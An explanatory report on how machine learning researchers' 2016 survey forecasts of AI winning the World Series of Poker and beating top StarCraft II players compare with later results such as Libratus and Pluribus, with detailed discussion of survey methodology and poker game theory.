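# How expert forecasts of superhuman poker and StarCraft play fared

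## Why were poker and StarCraft hard for AI, and where did it stand in mid-2016?

AI researchers have long tested their programs on poker and StarCraft. In poker, players bet on who holds the best hand. StarCraft is a science-fiction war game played on a computer. The original came out in 1998, and many professional leagues later moved to its sequel, StarCraft II. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine learning researchers between 3 May and 28 June 2016 when AI would be able to win the World Series of Poker, and when it would beat the best StarCraft II players.

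By mid-2016 computers had overtaken the best humans at checkers, chess and Go. In those games both players see the whole position, but a poker player cannot see the other players' cards, and a StarCraft player cannot see most of what the opponent is building. Researchers call games like these imperfect-information games.

### The same bet with a strong hand and a weak one

In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Anna and Ben each put one chip in the pot and take one card, and the higher card wins. Suppose Anna has the queen and Ben bets one more chip. She can call, which means matching the bet and comparing cards, or she can fold and give up the pot. She should fold if Ben has the king and call if he is bluffing with the jack, but his bet looks the same in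 both cases.

Anna's best play therefore depends on how often Ben bluffs. If he bets only with the king, she should fold to every bet, and his king never wins more than her first chip. If he also bets every jack, half his bets are bluffs and she profits by always calling. A call costs her one chip and wins three if he is bluffing (the two in the pot plus his bet), so she breaks even on calls when one bet in four is a bluff. Ben reaches that ratio by betting every king and, at random, one jack in three. Anna then gets the same average result whether she calls or folds.

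So whether betting the jack is a good move depends on how often Ben does it and what else he bets. Facebook (2019), presenting a later poker program, contrasted this with chess, where a good move stays good no matter how often a player makes it.

This undermines the method behind strong chess programs, which look some moves ahead, estimate the value of each position they reach and pick the move that leads to the best one. Brown and Sandholm (2019) give the example of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first but keeps the choice secret. If a program in the first seat assumes that the opponent will pick each option a third of the time, all three of its own options have an estimated value of zero. It then has no reason not to play rock every time, and an opponent who notices will beat it by always playing paper.

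Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) explain in *DeepStack* that the reasoning in full-size poker is also circular. A player's right decision depends on which cards the opponent probably holds. The opponent's earlier bets are evidence about that, but how to read them depends on what the opponent believed about the player's cards, and the player's own earlier bets shaped that belief. A program therefore cannot simply analyse one situation in isolation from the rest of the game. Size seems to have been the lesser obstacle. Bowling and colleagues point out that the smallest form of poker that people play competitively is smaller than checkers. Yet the first meaningful win by a program over poker professionals came 17 years after a program first won a game against the checkers world champion.

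StarCraft players see only the areas around their own units. A "fog of war" covers the rest of the map, so they have to send units out to scout, as *Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning* (2017) describes. Suppose a scout reaches the enemy base and finds hardly any soldiers. The opponent may have put all its resources into economic growth, in which case an immediate attack would win. Or the army may be waiting where the scout didn't look, in which case a player who sends troops away from home will lose the game. The opponent expects scouts and can arrange what they find, much as Ben can choose how often to bluff. The scout's information also goes out of date quickly, since the opponent keeps building.

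### Poker formats

The World Series of Poker is an annual series of tournaments, and its Main Event is the world championship of no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, five shared cards are dealt in stages, and players bet in four rounds. In no-limit games a player can bet any amount up to their whole stack of chips, while in limit games the rules fix the size of each bet. According to Card Player's *2016 World Series of Poker Main Event Draws 6,737 Entries* (2016), the 2016 Main Event had a $10,000 buy-in, the top 1,011 finishers won money, and the champion's share was $8 million.

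AI researchers had mostly worked on heads-up poker, the two-player form of the game, for a mathematical reason. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the two take turns in the better seat. Ben's mix of kings and jacks is a small part of such a strategy. Designers of a heads-up program therefore have a clear target, and a program that gets close to it doesn't need to work out its opponent's weaknesses.

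With three or more players, that guarantee disappears. Brown and Sandholm note that nobody knows an efficient general method for computing an equilibrium in such games, and that playing an equilibrium might not help. In their example, several lemonade sellers each pick a spot on a ring, and all want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each seller works out a different one and takes a place in it, the sellers will probably not end up evenly spaced.

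The other distinction is between a cash game and a tournament. In a cash game, chips are equivalent to money, and players can usually buy more when they run out. In a typical tournament, players who run out of chips are eliminated, play continues until one person has all the chips, and the prizes depend on the order of elimination (Gilbert, 2009, *The Independent Chip Model and Risk Aversion*).

*Computing an Approximate Jam/Fold Equilibrium for 3-player No-Limit Texas Hold'em Tournaments* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2008) gives an example in which tournament prizes change the correct play. Three players remain, with 5,000, 4,900 and 100 chips, and the prizes are $50, $30 and $20. The player with 100 chips folds and the leader bets everything. The player with 4,900 knows that calling would be an even gamble. In a cash game, calling and folding would be worth the same, ignoring the small forced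 bets. In the tournament, folding is worth an average of $40, because the player with 100 chips will soon go out and first and second place are then equally likely. Calling is worth an average of $35, because it leads about half the time to first place and half the time to third. The player with 4,900 should therefore fold.

The difference almost vanishes when only two players are left. It is large when several players remain and the next elimination will move all the others up to a much bigger prize, as happens at a final table. Kim (2025), in *Empirical Validation of the Independent Chip Model*, writes that tournaments call for "a completely different strategy" from cash games, and that mainstream poker AI research has generally ignored how stacks change from hand to hand, treating each hand as a new game from the same starting point. A program could therefore beat professionals heads-up,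 with stacks reset every hand, without having shown that it could handle a full table or the threat of elimination.

### StarCraft II

In a standard one-against-one StarCraft match, each player gathers resources, puts up buildings, raises an army and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings. A match can last a few minutes or an hour. Grace and colleagues listed four features of the game for their respondents: continuous time, a huge action space, enemies that are only partly visible, and long-term strategy, "e.g. preparing for and then hiding surprise attacks".

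StarCraft runs in continuous time, so both players issue orders at once and the position changes while they think. A player's speed is usually measured in actions per minute (APM). Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, put most people between 30 and 300 APM, with professionals often spiking above 500. They also estimate that a player chooses at each moment among roughly 10<sup>8</sup> possible actions, counting every unit or building to select and every point on the screen to click. A Go player has at most 361 points on which to place a stone.

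The long plans in StarCraft also make it harder for programs to learn by trial and error. A game takes thousands of actions, and an early choice of what to build may not show its effect until the armies meet much later. A program that loses must then identify which of those actions was the mistake.

Computers had an advantage in speed from the start. According to *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2* (2014), computer opponents typically issued many hundreds of orders a minute to try to overwhelm people who could not keep up. Humans often beat them anyway by choosing better technology and positions, or by using surprise.

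### The position in May and June 2016

In March 2016, two months before the survey opened, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go professionals. The win showed what learning combined with search could do in a very large game, but Go hides no information from its players. In heads-up no-limit hold'em, professionals were still ahead of AI. That game is similar in size to Go. Moravčík and colleagues count more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points in it and about 10<sup>170</sup> in Go.

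In January 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced that they had "essentially" solved heads-up limit hold'em. Even a perfect opponent could win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand against their strategy. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. They used the word "essentially" because someone who played the most damaging counter-strategy without mistakes, for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, would still not have enough results to show at the usual 95% confidence level that the strategy was beatable.

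In no-limit poker, however, humans still finished ahead. In spring 2015, four leading professionals played 80,000 hands against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, and won by $732,713 in chips. *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), the university's announcement, called the result a statistical tie because the lead fell just short of statistical significance. Moravčík and colleagues put the lead at 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand and cite a description of it as a "huge margin of victory". These descriptions can both be true. Facebook notes that luck commonly causes top professionals to lose money over 10,000 hands, so even a large gap in skill may not produce a statistically significant lead.

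Other evidence supports the less flattering account. Doug Polk, one of the four, judged Claudico good but not top-notch. Programs of its generation reduced the game's 10<sup>160</sup> situations to about 10<sup>14</sup> simplified ones, losing information in the process. Moravčík and colleagues report a test of the most an opponent could win from four such programs, including top entries from the 2016 computer poker championship. All four could lose more than three big blinds a hand, four times what a player would lose by folding every hand. Some of the survey's respondents may have seen Claudico themselves, since Brown and Sandholm (2015) demonstrated it at the 2015 NIPS conference, one of two conferences whose authors Grace and colleagues approached. No program had yet shown that it could beat top professionals at tables of more than two players.

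StarCraft programs, usually called bots, were much further behind. Their main contests did not use StarCraft II. The AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition in October and November 2015 ran on Brood War, the 1998 expansion of the original, whose core gameplay is the same. Its report included seven games between the three best bots and an expert human, Djem5. According to the commentary *StarCraft bots*, Djem5 made the bots "look helpless in every game", and Korean former professionals were far stronger than Djem5.

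Little had changed a year after the survey. In August 2017 Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, wrote that even amateurs could defeat the best bots, and their own learning programs made no significant progress on the full game. Dave Churchill, who organised a later contest, told MIT Technology Review that bots could beat some amateurs, but said of the top professionals, "We aren't even close." At the time of the survey, there was also no public sign of a large effort to close the gap. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) dates the announcement of DeepMind and Blizzard's StarCraft II project to November 2016, more than four months after the last survey response.

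### What "too early" and "too late" mean

Grace and colleagues treat each respondent's forecast of a date as a curve rather than a single year. The curve gives, for every future year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. For example, a forecaster in 2016 might put that probability at 10% for 2018, 50% for 2021 and 90% for 2030. The median of this forecast is 2021, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

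If a forecaster's median is 2021 and the event comes in 2024, the median was too early and the forecaster overestimated progress. If the event comes in 2019, the median was too late and the forecaster underestimated progress. The word "overestimated" can mislead on its own, because a forecaster who names too late a year overestimates the date but underestimates progress. The direction of the error can also be clear before the event happens. If it still hasn't happened by the end of 2026, a median of 2021 is at least five years too early.

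An event arriving before or after a forecaster's median date is weak evidence of poor judgment. Even forecasters whose probabilities are exactly right should see about half of all events arrive before their medians and half after. The hypothetical forecaster gave both 2019 and 2024 a fair chance. An event in 2017, or none by 2035, would be stronger evidence of poor judgment, because the forecaster thought both outcomes unlikely.

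## What did the 2016 survey ask, and what did researchers predict?

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) answered in May and June. Most respondents worked at universities. Their main field was machine learning, though some came from statistics, theoretical computer science or neuroscience. The survey team did not select them for their knowledge of games, and most had probably never built a poker or StarCraft program.

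Because people who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it, Grace and colleagues kept the subject out of their invitation and later compared respondents with a sample of authors who hadn't replied. The respondents were somewhat more junior (8.6 years past the start of their doctorates on average, versus 11.1) and had fewer citations. These differences probably matter little, because neither seniority nor citations predicted answers to the survey's main question, which was when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

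Poker and StarCraft were two of 32 narrower milestones, which also included folding laundry and writing a bestseller. Each respondent saw four of these, chosen at random. Thirty-seven people got the poker question and 24 got the StarCraft question, the fewest for any milestone.

Respondents probably answered quickly. AI Impacts, the research project that Grace and Salvatier worked for, has put the questionnaire online as *2016 ESPAI questions printout*. The introduction estimated 12 minutes for the whole survey and asked people for their "current best guesses". The questionnaire had seven parts, and the four milestones made up one of them. If each part took equally long, a respondent would have spent about 25 seconds on each milestone.

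### The wording of the two milestones

The poker item read in full, "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker." It didn't specify which event. The Main Event is the obvious candidate, but the series also includes tournaments in other forms of poker.

The item also didn't define "well enough." Luck matters so much in a single tournament with thousands of entrants that even the best player has only a small chance of winning, so respondents are very unlikely to have pictured a program that would probably win. Some may have imagined a program that plays as well as a typical champion, and others one that plays better than any human. A program could reach the first level years before the second.

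The StarCraft item was more exact. The program had to "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time" when "given a video of the screen". This means it has to work from the picture that a human player sees. A program that receives the position and health of every unit as a list of numbers doesn't qualify.

The respondents saw this condition in full, but readers of the published paper can easily miss it. In the paper's list of milestones, the StarCraft entry breaks off after "at least 50", both in the 2017 version and in Grace and colleagues' journal version of July 2018. This is probably a typesetting error, because LaTeX, the software in which researchers write most papers of this kind, skips the rest of a line after a percent sign.

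Even the full sentence doesn't limit how fast the program may act or specify how many players or games a fair test would need. The questionnaire gave only about one respondent in ten a box for comments on how they had interpreted the milestones, so few of the people who got these two items could explain their reading of them.

### What "feasible" means

Respondents predicted when each task would become feasible, not the date of a victory. The questionnaire defined a task as feasible when "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. Respondents were instructed to ignore whether any lab would choose to.

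The first part of this definition moves the forecast dates up to a year earlier. Suppose a respondent thought that a top lab, working at full effort, would finish a winning poker program in June 2020. The task would then become feasible around June 2019, so the right answer in June 2016 was three years. A public win can therefore come up to a year after the forecast date and still agree with the forecast. Levermore (2023) applied the definition this way when scoring the survey's milestones. Writing about six and a half years after the survey, he compared what labs had publicly achieved by then with the forecasts for the first five and a half years.

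The second part makes it harder to show that a forecast was too early. A public win proves that a task had become feasible, but a lack of wins is harder to interpret, because the labs may have been able to do the task and spent their money on something else. If several rich labs try hard for years and fail, that is good evidence that the task is still out of reach, but if none of them tries, there is very little evidence either way.

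### Two ways of asking, and the answers

Grace and colleagues split the respondents in half. One half got fixed-probability questions: how many years until the task is feasible with a small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%)? The other half got fixed-years questions: how likely is the task to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years? (The appendix to the paper gives the middle figure as 25 years, but the questionnaire has 20.)

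The table below gives the median answers from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), followed by the aggregate medians from the paper. The calendar dates count from 1 June 2016, roughly the middle of the survey period.

| | Poker | StarCraft |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed-probability question** | | |
| 10% chance | 1 year (June 2017) | 2 years (June 2018) |
| 50% chance | 3 years (June 2019) | 5 years (June 2021) |
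| 90% chance | 5.5 years (December 2021) | 10 years (June 2026) |
| **Fixed-years question** | | |
| Within 10 years (by June 2026) | 70% | 70% |
| Within 20 years (by June 2036) | 90% | 90% |
| Within 50 years (by June 2066) | 99% | 99% |
| **Both groups combined** | | |
| Aggregate median | 3.6 years (January 2020) | 6 years (June 2022) |
| Number of respondents | 37 | 24 |

Both tasks looked easy compared with the survey's other milestones. On the fixed-probability question, poker had the earliest 50% date of all 32 milestones. On the fixed-years question, poker and StarCraft each got a ten-year probability of 70%, and only playing the computer game Angry Birds got a higher one.

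### How the aggregate median works

The paper's headline figures, 3.6 and 6 years, are not the median answers to any question. Grace and colleagues calculated them in three steps.

They first fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers to get a full probability curve, which starts at zero and rises towards 100%. A shape *k* and a scale *θ* determine each curve. The chance that the task becomes feasible right around time *t* is proportional to *t*<sup>*k*−1</sup>*e*<sup>−*t*/*θ*</sup>, and the curve's height at *t* is the sum of these chances up to then. A larger *θ* stretches the curve over more years. A larger *k* makes the curve rise later and narrows the spread of likely dates relative to the median date. For each respondent, they chose the *k* and *θ* that minimized the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers. A curve with two adjustable numbers usually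 can't pass through three points exactly, so it may slightly miss a respondent's own 50% date.

Next, they averaged the curves. With *n* respondents, the aggregate forecast at time *t* is

F(*t*) = [F<sub>1</sub>(*t*) + F<sub>2</sub>(*t*) + … + F<sub>*n*</sub>(*t*)] / *n*

where F<sub>1</sub> is the first respondent's curve, and so on. Finally, they read off the time at which this average reaches 50%.

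An invented case with two respondents shows why the result differs from the median answer. The first gives a 10% chance by 0.3 years, 50% by 2 years and 90% by 6.6 years. The second gives times five times as long, at 1.5, 10 and 33 years. The median of their 50% answers is 6 years, halfway between 2 and 10. But after 4 years the first respondent's curve has reached 75% and the second's 24%, which averages to just under 50%, so the aggregate median is about 4.1 years.

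The aggregate median can also be later than the median answer. Suppose the second respondent still says 10 years for an even chance but is much surer of it, with 10% at 8 years and 90% at 12. The median answer is still 6 years. But at 6 years the first respondent's curve is at 88% and the second's is close to zero, so the average is about 44%. It reaches 50% between 7 and 8 years. The aggregate median therefore depends on how sure each person is as well as on the dates they name.

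The paper's list of milestones labels these figures only "median", which can be confusing. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, takes the word to mean the 50% point of the averaged curves. The poker figures differ (3 versus 3.6 years), as do the StarCraft figures (5 versus 6 years), partly because the averages also include people who were asked the fixed-years question.

### The two groups disagreed

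The answers to the two questions should have agreed, apart from chance differences between the groups, but they differed, more clearly for poker. The fixed-probability group's median answer put a 90% chance at 5.5 years. The probability that a task has become feasible can't fall as time passes, so by ten years it should be higher still. A gamma curve fitted to that group's three medians reaches about 99% at ten years, but the other group's median answer for ten years was 70%. That answer leaves a 30% chance that winning at poker would still be out of reach in June 2026, compared with about 1% under the fitted curve.

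For StarCraft no curve is necessary, because both groups gave an answer for exactly ten years. One said 90% and the other 70%.

The fixed-years group's answers can also be converted into an approximate date for a 50% chance. A gamma curve that reaches 70% at 10 years, 91% at 20 and almost 100% at 50 is very close to the group's medians for both games. That curve passes 50% at about 5.8 years, or early 2022. The fixed-probability group's date was less than a year earlier for StarCraft, but almost three years earlier for poker.

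This calculation relies heavily on the curve, since the fixed-years group gave no probability for any date before 2026. The published aggregate medians have the same weakness, because both fall within the first ten years, where about half of the averaged curves depend on the assumed gamma shape and on answers about later dates.

The fixed-years group also gave the same medians for poker as for StarCraft. Its question may have been too coarse to separate two tasks that people expected AI to achieve within a few years of each other. The evidence that researchers expected AI to succeed at poker first therefore comes mostly from the other half of the sample, perhaps 18 people for poker and 12 for StarCraft.

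The same thing happened on the survey's main question, about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The fixed-probability group's median answer was an even chance in 40 years, while the other group gave 30% for the same period. Grace (2017), in *When do ML Researchers Think Specific Tasks will be Automated?*, reports that the median respondent thought either 28 or 16 of the 32 milestones likely within ten years, depending on the question. She concludes that the guesses are "not super reliable", though better than nothing.

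Levermore could compare the two groups directly on ten milestones. The fixed-years forecasts were later for five, the same for three and earlier for two.

The numbers in the question may be part of the explanation. People may take "10 years", "20 years" and "50 years" as a hint about when such things happen. Someone who answers 99% for the first date also has almost no room to go higher for the other two, so they may prefer a lower figure. The fixed-probability question could cause a different error if overconfidence leads people to name a 90% date too close to their 50% date.

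Grace and colleagues knew that earlier research had found such differences, but they saw "no clear guidance" on which kind of question gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged over both. That choice is reasonable, but it means the 3.6-year figure for poker combines the answers of two groups with quite different expectations.

### How precise are the forecasts?

The decimal in "3.6 years" suggests more precision than 37 quick guesses can support. If the two kinds of question went to equal numbers of people, the StarCraft median of 5 years comes from about 12 respondents. With 12 people drawn at random from a large population, one can be about 95% confident only that the population's median lies between their third-earliest and third-latest answers. If those two answers were 3 and 10 years, for example, the true median could be anywhere in that range. For poker, with about 18 people,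 the limits are the fifth-earliest and fifth-latest answers, which give a better but still rough estimate.

Chance also affects the makeup of such a small group. On the survey's main question, the aggregate forecast was 30 years among respondents who had studied in Asia and 74 years among those who had studied in North America. A few more people from one region could therefore shift a forecast based on 24 answers. The effect may be smaller for tasks that everyone expects soon, but even for those the evidence is mixed. Grace and colleagues found that the two groups' forecasts differed by only 0.4 years for truck driving but by about ten years for retail sales.

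For the main question, Grace and colleagues estimated how much the result would change if other researchers had answered, by drawing 10,000 new samples from their own respondents and recalculating the curve each time. Their list of milestones includes no such margin of error for poker or StarCraft. The paper's timeline shows bars around many of the dates, but these run from the 25% point to the 75% point of the averaged curve, so they measure how unsure the respondents were, not the sampling error.

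The answers look like round guesses. For 13 of the 32 milestones, including ones as different as transcribing speech and assembling LEGO sets, the median answers for a 10% and a 50% chance were exactly 5 and 10 years. StarCraft had the same medians (2, 5 and 10 years) as a milestone about learning Atari games in 20 minutes.

The researchers seem to have expected winning poker to become feasible around 2019 to 2022 and winning StarCraft around 2021 or 2022, with a wider margin of error for StarCraft. A difference of one year from the aggregate median would be too small to show that researchers in general predicted too early or too late. The conflict between the two framings matters more for later dates. A poker program that only became good enough in 2025 would have surprised the fixed-probability group, but the fixed-years group gave a substantial chance to an even longer wait.

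### Publication came after Libratus

The paper appeared in May 2017, eleven months after the last response. Grace explained that the team had held back the results to preserve their news value for academic publishers. In January 2017, while the results were still unpublished, the Carnegie Mellon program Libratus beat four professionals at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands, as the blog post *Hail Libratus! AI beats human pros in no-limit Texas Hold'em* (2017) reported. The match was a large step that the respondents had not seen when they answered, although it was not a World Series tournament. Neither the 2017 paper nor the 2018 journal version mentions the match.

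Press reports presented the 2016 forecast as if it were current. Lubin, in *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything*, wrote that bots would probably be able to win the World Series of Poker "After four years". A reader in mid-2017 would naturally have taken this to mean 2021, over a year later than the aggregate median. ScienceAlert wrote of AI winning the tournament "within a decade". It cited AlphaGo's latest win at Go as a sign that the researchers might have been too conservative, but didn't mention the poker match four months earlier.

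AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* lists 23 outlets and blogs that covered the survey, most of which only summarised its findings. The list's short descriptions of this coverage mention Go twice but don't mention poker.

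## When did AI beat top poker players, and did that fulfil the forecast?

Programs beat professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em within eight months of the survey, and at six-player tables in July 2019. No program seems to have entered a World Series tournament, let alone won one. The researchers' poker forecast was therefore too late if beating professionals heads-up counts as playing "well enough to win the World Series of Poker", nearly right if the standard is beating them at six-player tables, and too early if a program must actually win a World Series tournament.

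### DeepStack and Libratus

Moravčík and colleagues at the University of Alberta tested DeepStack first. They recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries and asked each to play 3,000 hands online between 7 November and 12 December 2016. Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack won by an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Professionals consider 50 a sizable margin. The lead was more than four standard errors above zero, so it was very unlikely to be luck.

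To judge individual players, the team used AIVAT, a method that estimates how much of each result came from the cards and from DeepStack's own random choices, and subtracts it. This cut the standard deviation of the results by 85%, making 3,000 hands about as informative as 130,000 uncorrected ones. Only 11 players finished all their hands. DeepStack led against all of them, and ten of those leads were statistically significant.

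The players may not have been at their best. Only the top three won prizes, the largest being 5,000 Canadian dollars, and players could play up to four games at once. Brown and Sandholm, who built the rival program Libratus, also point out that these professionals did not specialise in heads-up no-limit hold'em.

Libratus played four leading specialists, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, from 11 to 30 January 2017. They played 120,000 hands, and the four players shared $200,000, of which $120,000 depended on their results. Libratus finished ahead of all four and won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The p-value was 0.0002, so evenly matched sides would produce a result this lopsided about twice in 10,000 matches. Less than two years earlier, Carnegie Mellon's previous program, Claudico, had lost to professionals by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

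The main advance was that DeepStack and Libratus recalculated their strategy during a hand, using the actual cards and bets. Earlier programs followed a complete strategy worked out in advance for a simplified game. Brown and Sandholm measured the effect of recalculating by playing Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their own program that had won the 2016 computer championship. With only its precomputed strategy, Libratus lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, within the margin of error. When it also recalculated, it won by 63 thousandths. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its two closest rivals by only 12 and 24 thousandths.

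Researchers had known since 2014 how to recalculate part of a hand without giving the opponent a new weakness to attack, but in practice programs that did so had played worse than those using a cruder method. Someone judging the field in June 2016 by its best programs would have had little reason to expect such a jump within months.

### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player poker. In the main experiment, one copy played against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The group included all four of Libratus's opponents and Greg Merson, a former World Series Main Event champion. Over 12 days and 10,000 hands, Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand after the AIVAT correction. Facebook, which worked on the project with Carnegie Mellon, estimated that this would be about $1,000 an hour if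 each chip were worth a dollar.

In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Darren Elias held the record for World Poker Tour titles and Chris Ferguson had won six World Series of Poker events. One of Ferguson's wins was the Main Event. The copies could not team up against the human, because Pluribus has no information about who its opponents are and doesn't adapt to them. Elias and Ferguson lost by an average of 0.032 big blinds per hand.

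These results are statistically weaker than those of Libratus. The p-values were 0.028 for the main experiment and 0.014 for the second, both from one-tailed tests, which check only whether Pluribus was winning. A two-tailed test, the kind Moravčík and colleagues used for DeepStack, would double them, putting the main result at 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. But the two experiments used different players, and Pluribus came out ahead in both. Pooling them with Stouffer's method, a standard way to combine independent tests, gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.002.

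The experiments therefore give good evidence that Pluribus was better than these professionals as a group, but they don't show that it was better than each of them. Ferguson's loss was small enough that it could have been bad luck (p = 0.107), and Brown and Sandholm could not measure the individual win rates of the 13 players in the main experiment with any confidence.

### Could a lab have done it sooner?

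Survey respondents predicted when the task would become feasible, meaning that a top lab could do it in less than a year. Brown and Sandholm submitted the Pluribus paper on 31 May 2019, so beating professionals at a table of six was feasible by about June 2018 at the latest, two years after the survey. Carnegie Mellon had a winning program for heads-up poker eight months after the survey began, so that task was already feasible while respondents were answering.

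The little computing power Pluribus needed suggests that the six-player task might have been feasible even before June 2018. Its precomputed strategy took eight days to produce on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, compared with about 15 million for Libratus, according to Fortune (2019). Brown and Sandholm estimate that renting the computing power would have cost about $144. During play, Pluribus ran on two processors of a model that Intel had launched in 2014, while AlphaGo had used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips against Lee Sedol.

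A lab in 2016 could easily have afforded the hardware, but it would also have needed the ideas. The most important one addresses the weakness in the rock-paper-scissors example, where a program assumes that its opponent will never adapt. Pluribus looks ahead to a certain point in the hand and assumes that each player can then choose among four ways of playing the rest: its precomputed strategy, or versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. A predictable plan does badly against at least one of these, so the program looks for a more balanced one. Brown and Sandholm had published this technique in 2018, but only for two-player games. It is unclear how quickly another lab would have found it in 2016.

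### The forecast under three readings

The table compares three interpretations of the milestone with the answers to the fixed-probability question. Those answers gave a 10% chance of reaching the milestone by June 2017, 50% by June 2019 and 90% by December 2021.

| Reading | First public success | Years after 1 June 2016 | Feasible by the survey's definition | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
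| Beat top professionals heads-up | Libratus, 30 January 2017 | 0.7 | Already in June 2016 | Too late |
| Beat top professionals at a table of six | Pluribus, 11 July 2019 | 3.1 | By about June 2018 | Nearly right, or about a year too late |
| Win a World Series tournament | None known by early December 2026 | More than 10.5 | Unknown | Too early, if only an actual win counts |

If heads-up play is enough, the researchers clearly underestimated progress. Libratus won four months before the date by which they gave only a 10% chance of success, and more than two years before their 50% date. However, the question required more than heads-up play. A tournament such as the Main Event comes down to two players only at the end, and a program that could play only heads-up poker would be very unlikely to get that far.

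If the forecast is read as referring to six-player poker, it was close. The announcement of Pluribus came about six weeks after the 50% date and half a year before the aggregate median of January 2020. The task was feasible by June 2018 at the latest, and measured against that month, the 50% date was a year too late and the aggregate median about a year and a half too late. Those errors are small for a forecast whose 10% and 90% dates were four and a half years apart.

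The third reading takes "win the World Series of Poker" literally. *Poker AI* (Pinheiro, 2026) covers early programs through to the present, and the last landmark program it lists is Pluribus. News coverage up to late 2026 doesn't appear to mention any program playing in a World Series event. The 90% date passed five years ago, so on this reading the researchers were much too optimistic.

But the lack of a win is weak evidence about what AI can do, because no lab seems to have tried. Brown told Scientific American in 2019, "We're going to close the books on poker now" (*Humans Fold*). Under the survey's definition of feasible, a loss of interest shouldn't count against the forecast. Online poker sites also ban programs, and GGPoker requires players to make every decision themselves, according to Patrickson's *AI Poker Bots*. Anyone whose program secretly won an online tournament would therefore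 have good reason not to disclose it.

Luck makes an actual win an even poorer test. The 2016 Main Event had 6,737 entries, so a program ten times as likely to win as the average entrant would have had a chance of about 1 in 670, and could easily play every year for centuries without winning. A single win wouldn't prove much either. Card Player's *Limit Hold’em Newcomer Denies Glaser, Ausmus, Lonis In WSOP Championship* reported that Dong Chen won the $10,000 limit hold'em championship in 2026 in only his second tournament in that form of poker. Chen had won a World Series event before, but several of the other finalists had far more experience of limit hold'em.

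### Is beating a table of six enough?

The six-player reading fits the item best, because the item describes a level of play ("well enough to win") and hold'em tournaments are mostly played at tables of more than two people. But Pluribus did not play in a tournament, and its results leave several gaps in the evidence.

Main Event tables usually seat nine, and each extra player adds hidden information and increases the computing needed to look ahead. Brown and Sandholm write that this would make the methods of DeepStack and Libratus impractical, which is partly why Pluribus uses a different one. Still, the largest theoretical obstacle comes with the move from two players to three, when equilibrium play loses its guarantee, and Pluribus had already shown that a program could win without that guarantee. A nine-player version might need far more computing, but even a thousand times the cost of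 Pluribus's training would be only about $144,000.

Stack sizes are a more serious problem. Libratus and its opponents started every hand with 200 big blinds each, and Pluribus prepared for stacks of 100. In a tournament, stacks range from a few big blinds to several hundred. In *Empirical Validation of the Independent Chip Model*, Kim tests the formula that players commonly use to convert chips into expected prize money. The formula assumes that a player with 20% of the chips has a 20% chance of coming first, and calculates the chances of lower places in a similar way. Kim compared it with real results from 1,504 late-stage chip counts and found that it slightly undervalues large stacks and overvalues small ones.

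The formula also doesn't account for who has to post the next forced bets. In *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs*, Li and Huang (2026) calculated the effect in a three-player tournament with a $1 million prize pool. When all three players had equal stacks, the formula valued each position at $333,333, but the true values in their model ranged from $322,973 for the player posting the big blind to $341,568 for the player posting nothing. A strategy based on their values won an average of $214 more per hand than one based on the formula.

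Li and Huang made the calculation manageable by allowing players only to bet everything or fold. Their study appeared in August 2026, seven years after Pluribus, and suggests that published research is still far from solving full tournament poker. To win, though, a program only has to play better than its opponents, and human professionals rely on the same imperfect formula. A lab could probably have trained a program like Pluribus to maximise prize money instead of chips, although nobody appears to have shown publicly that such a program would beat professionals.

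Pluribus's fixed strategy might be a handicap in a large tournament, where many entrants are amateurs. If Anna in the Kuhn poker example is a beginner who always folds, Ben could win more by betting every jack instead of keeping his balanced mix, but a program with a fixed strategy would never make that change. Human professionals routinely adjust to weak players, so they might win chips from amateurs faster than Pluribus would.

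The handicap is limited because weak players also make mistakes that lose money against any sound strategy. DeepStack did not look for its opponents' weaknesses either, yet it won an average of 394 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the players who finished, compared with 70 from the best of them. Nobody has measured whether a program like Pluribus would win more than a top professional at a table of amateurs.

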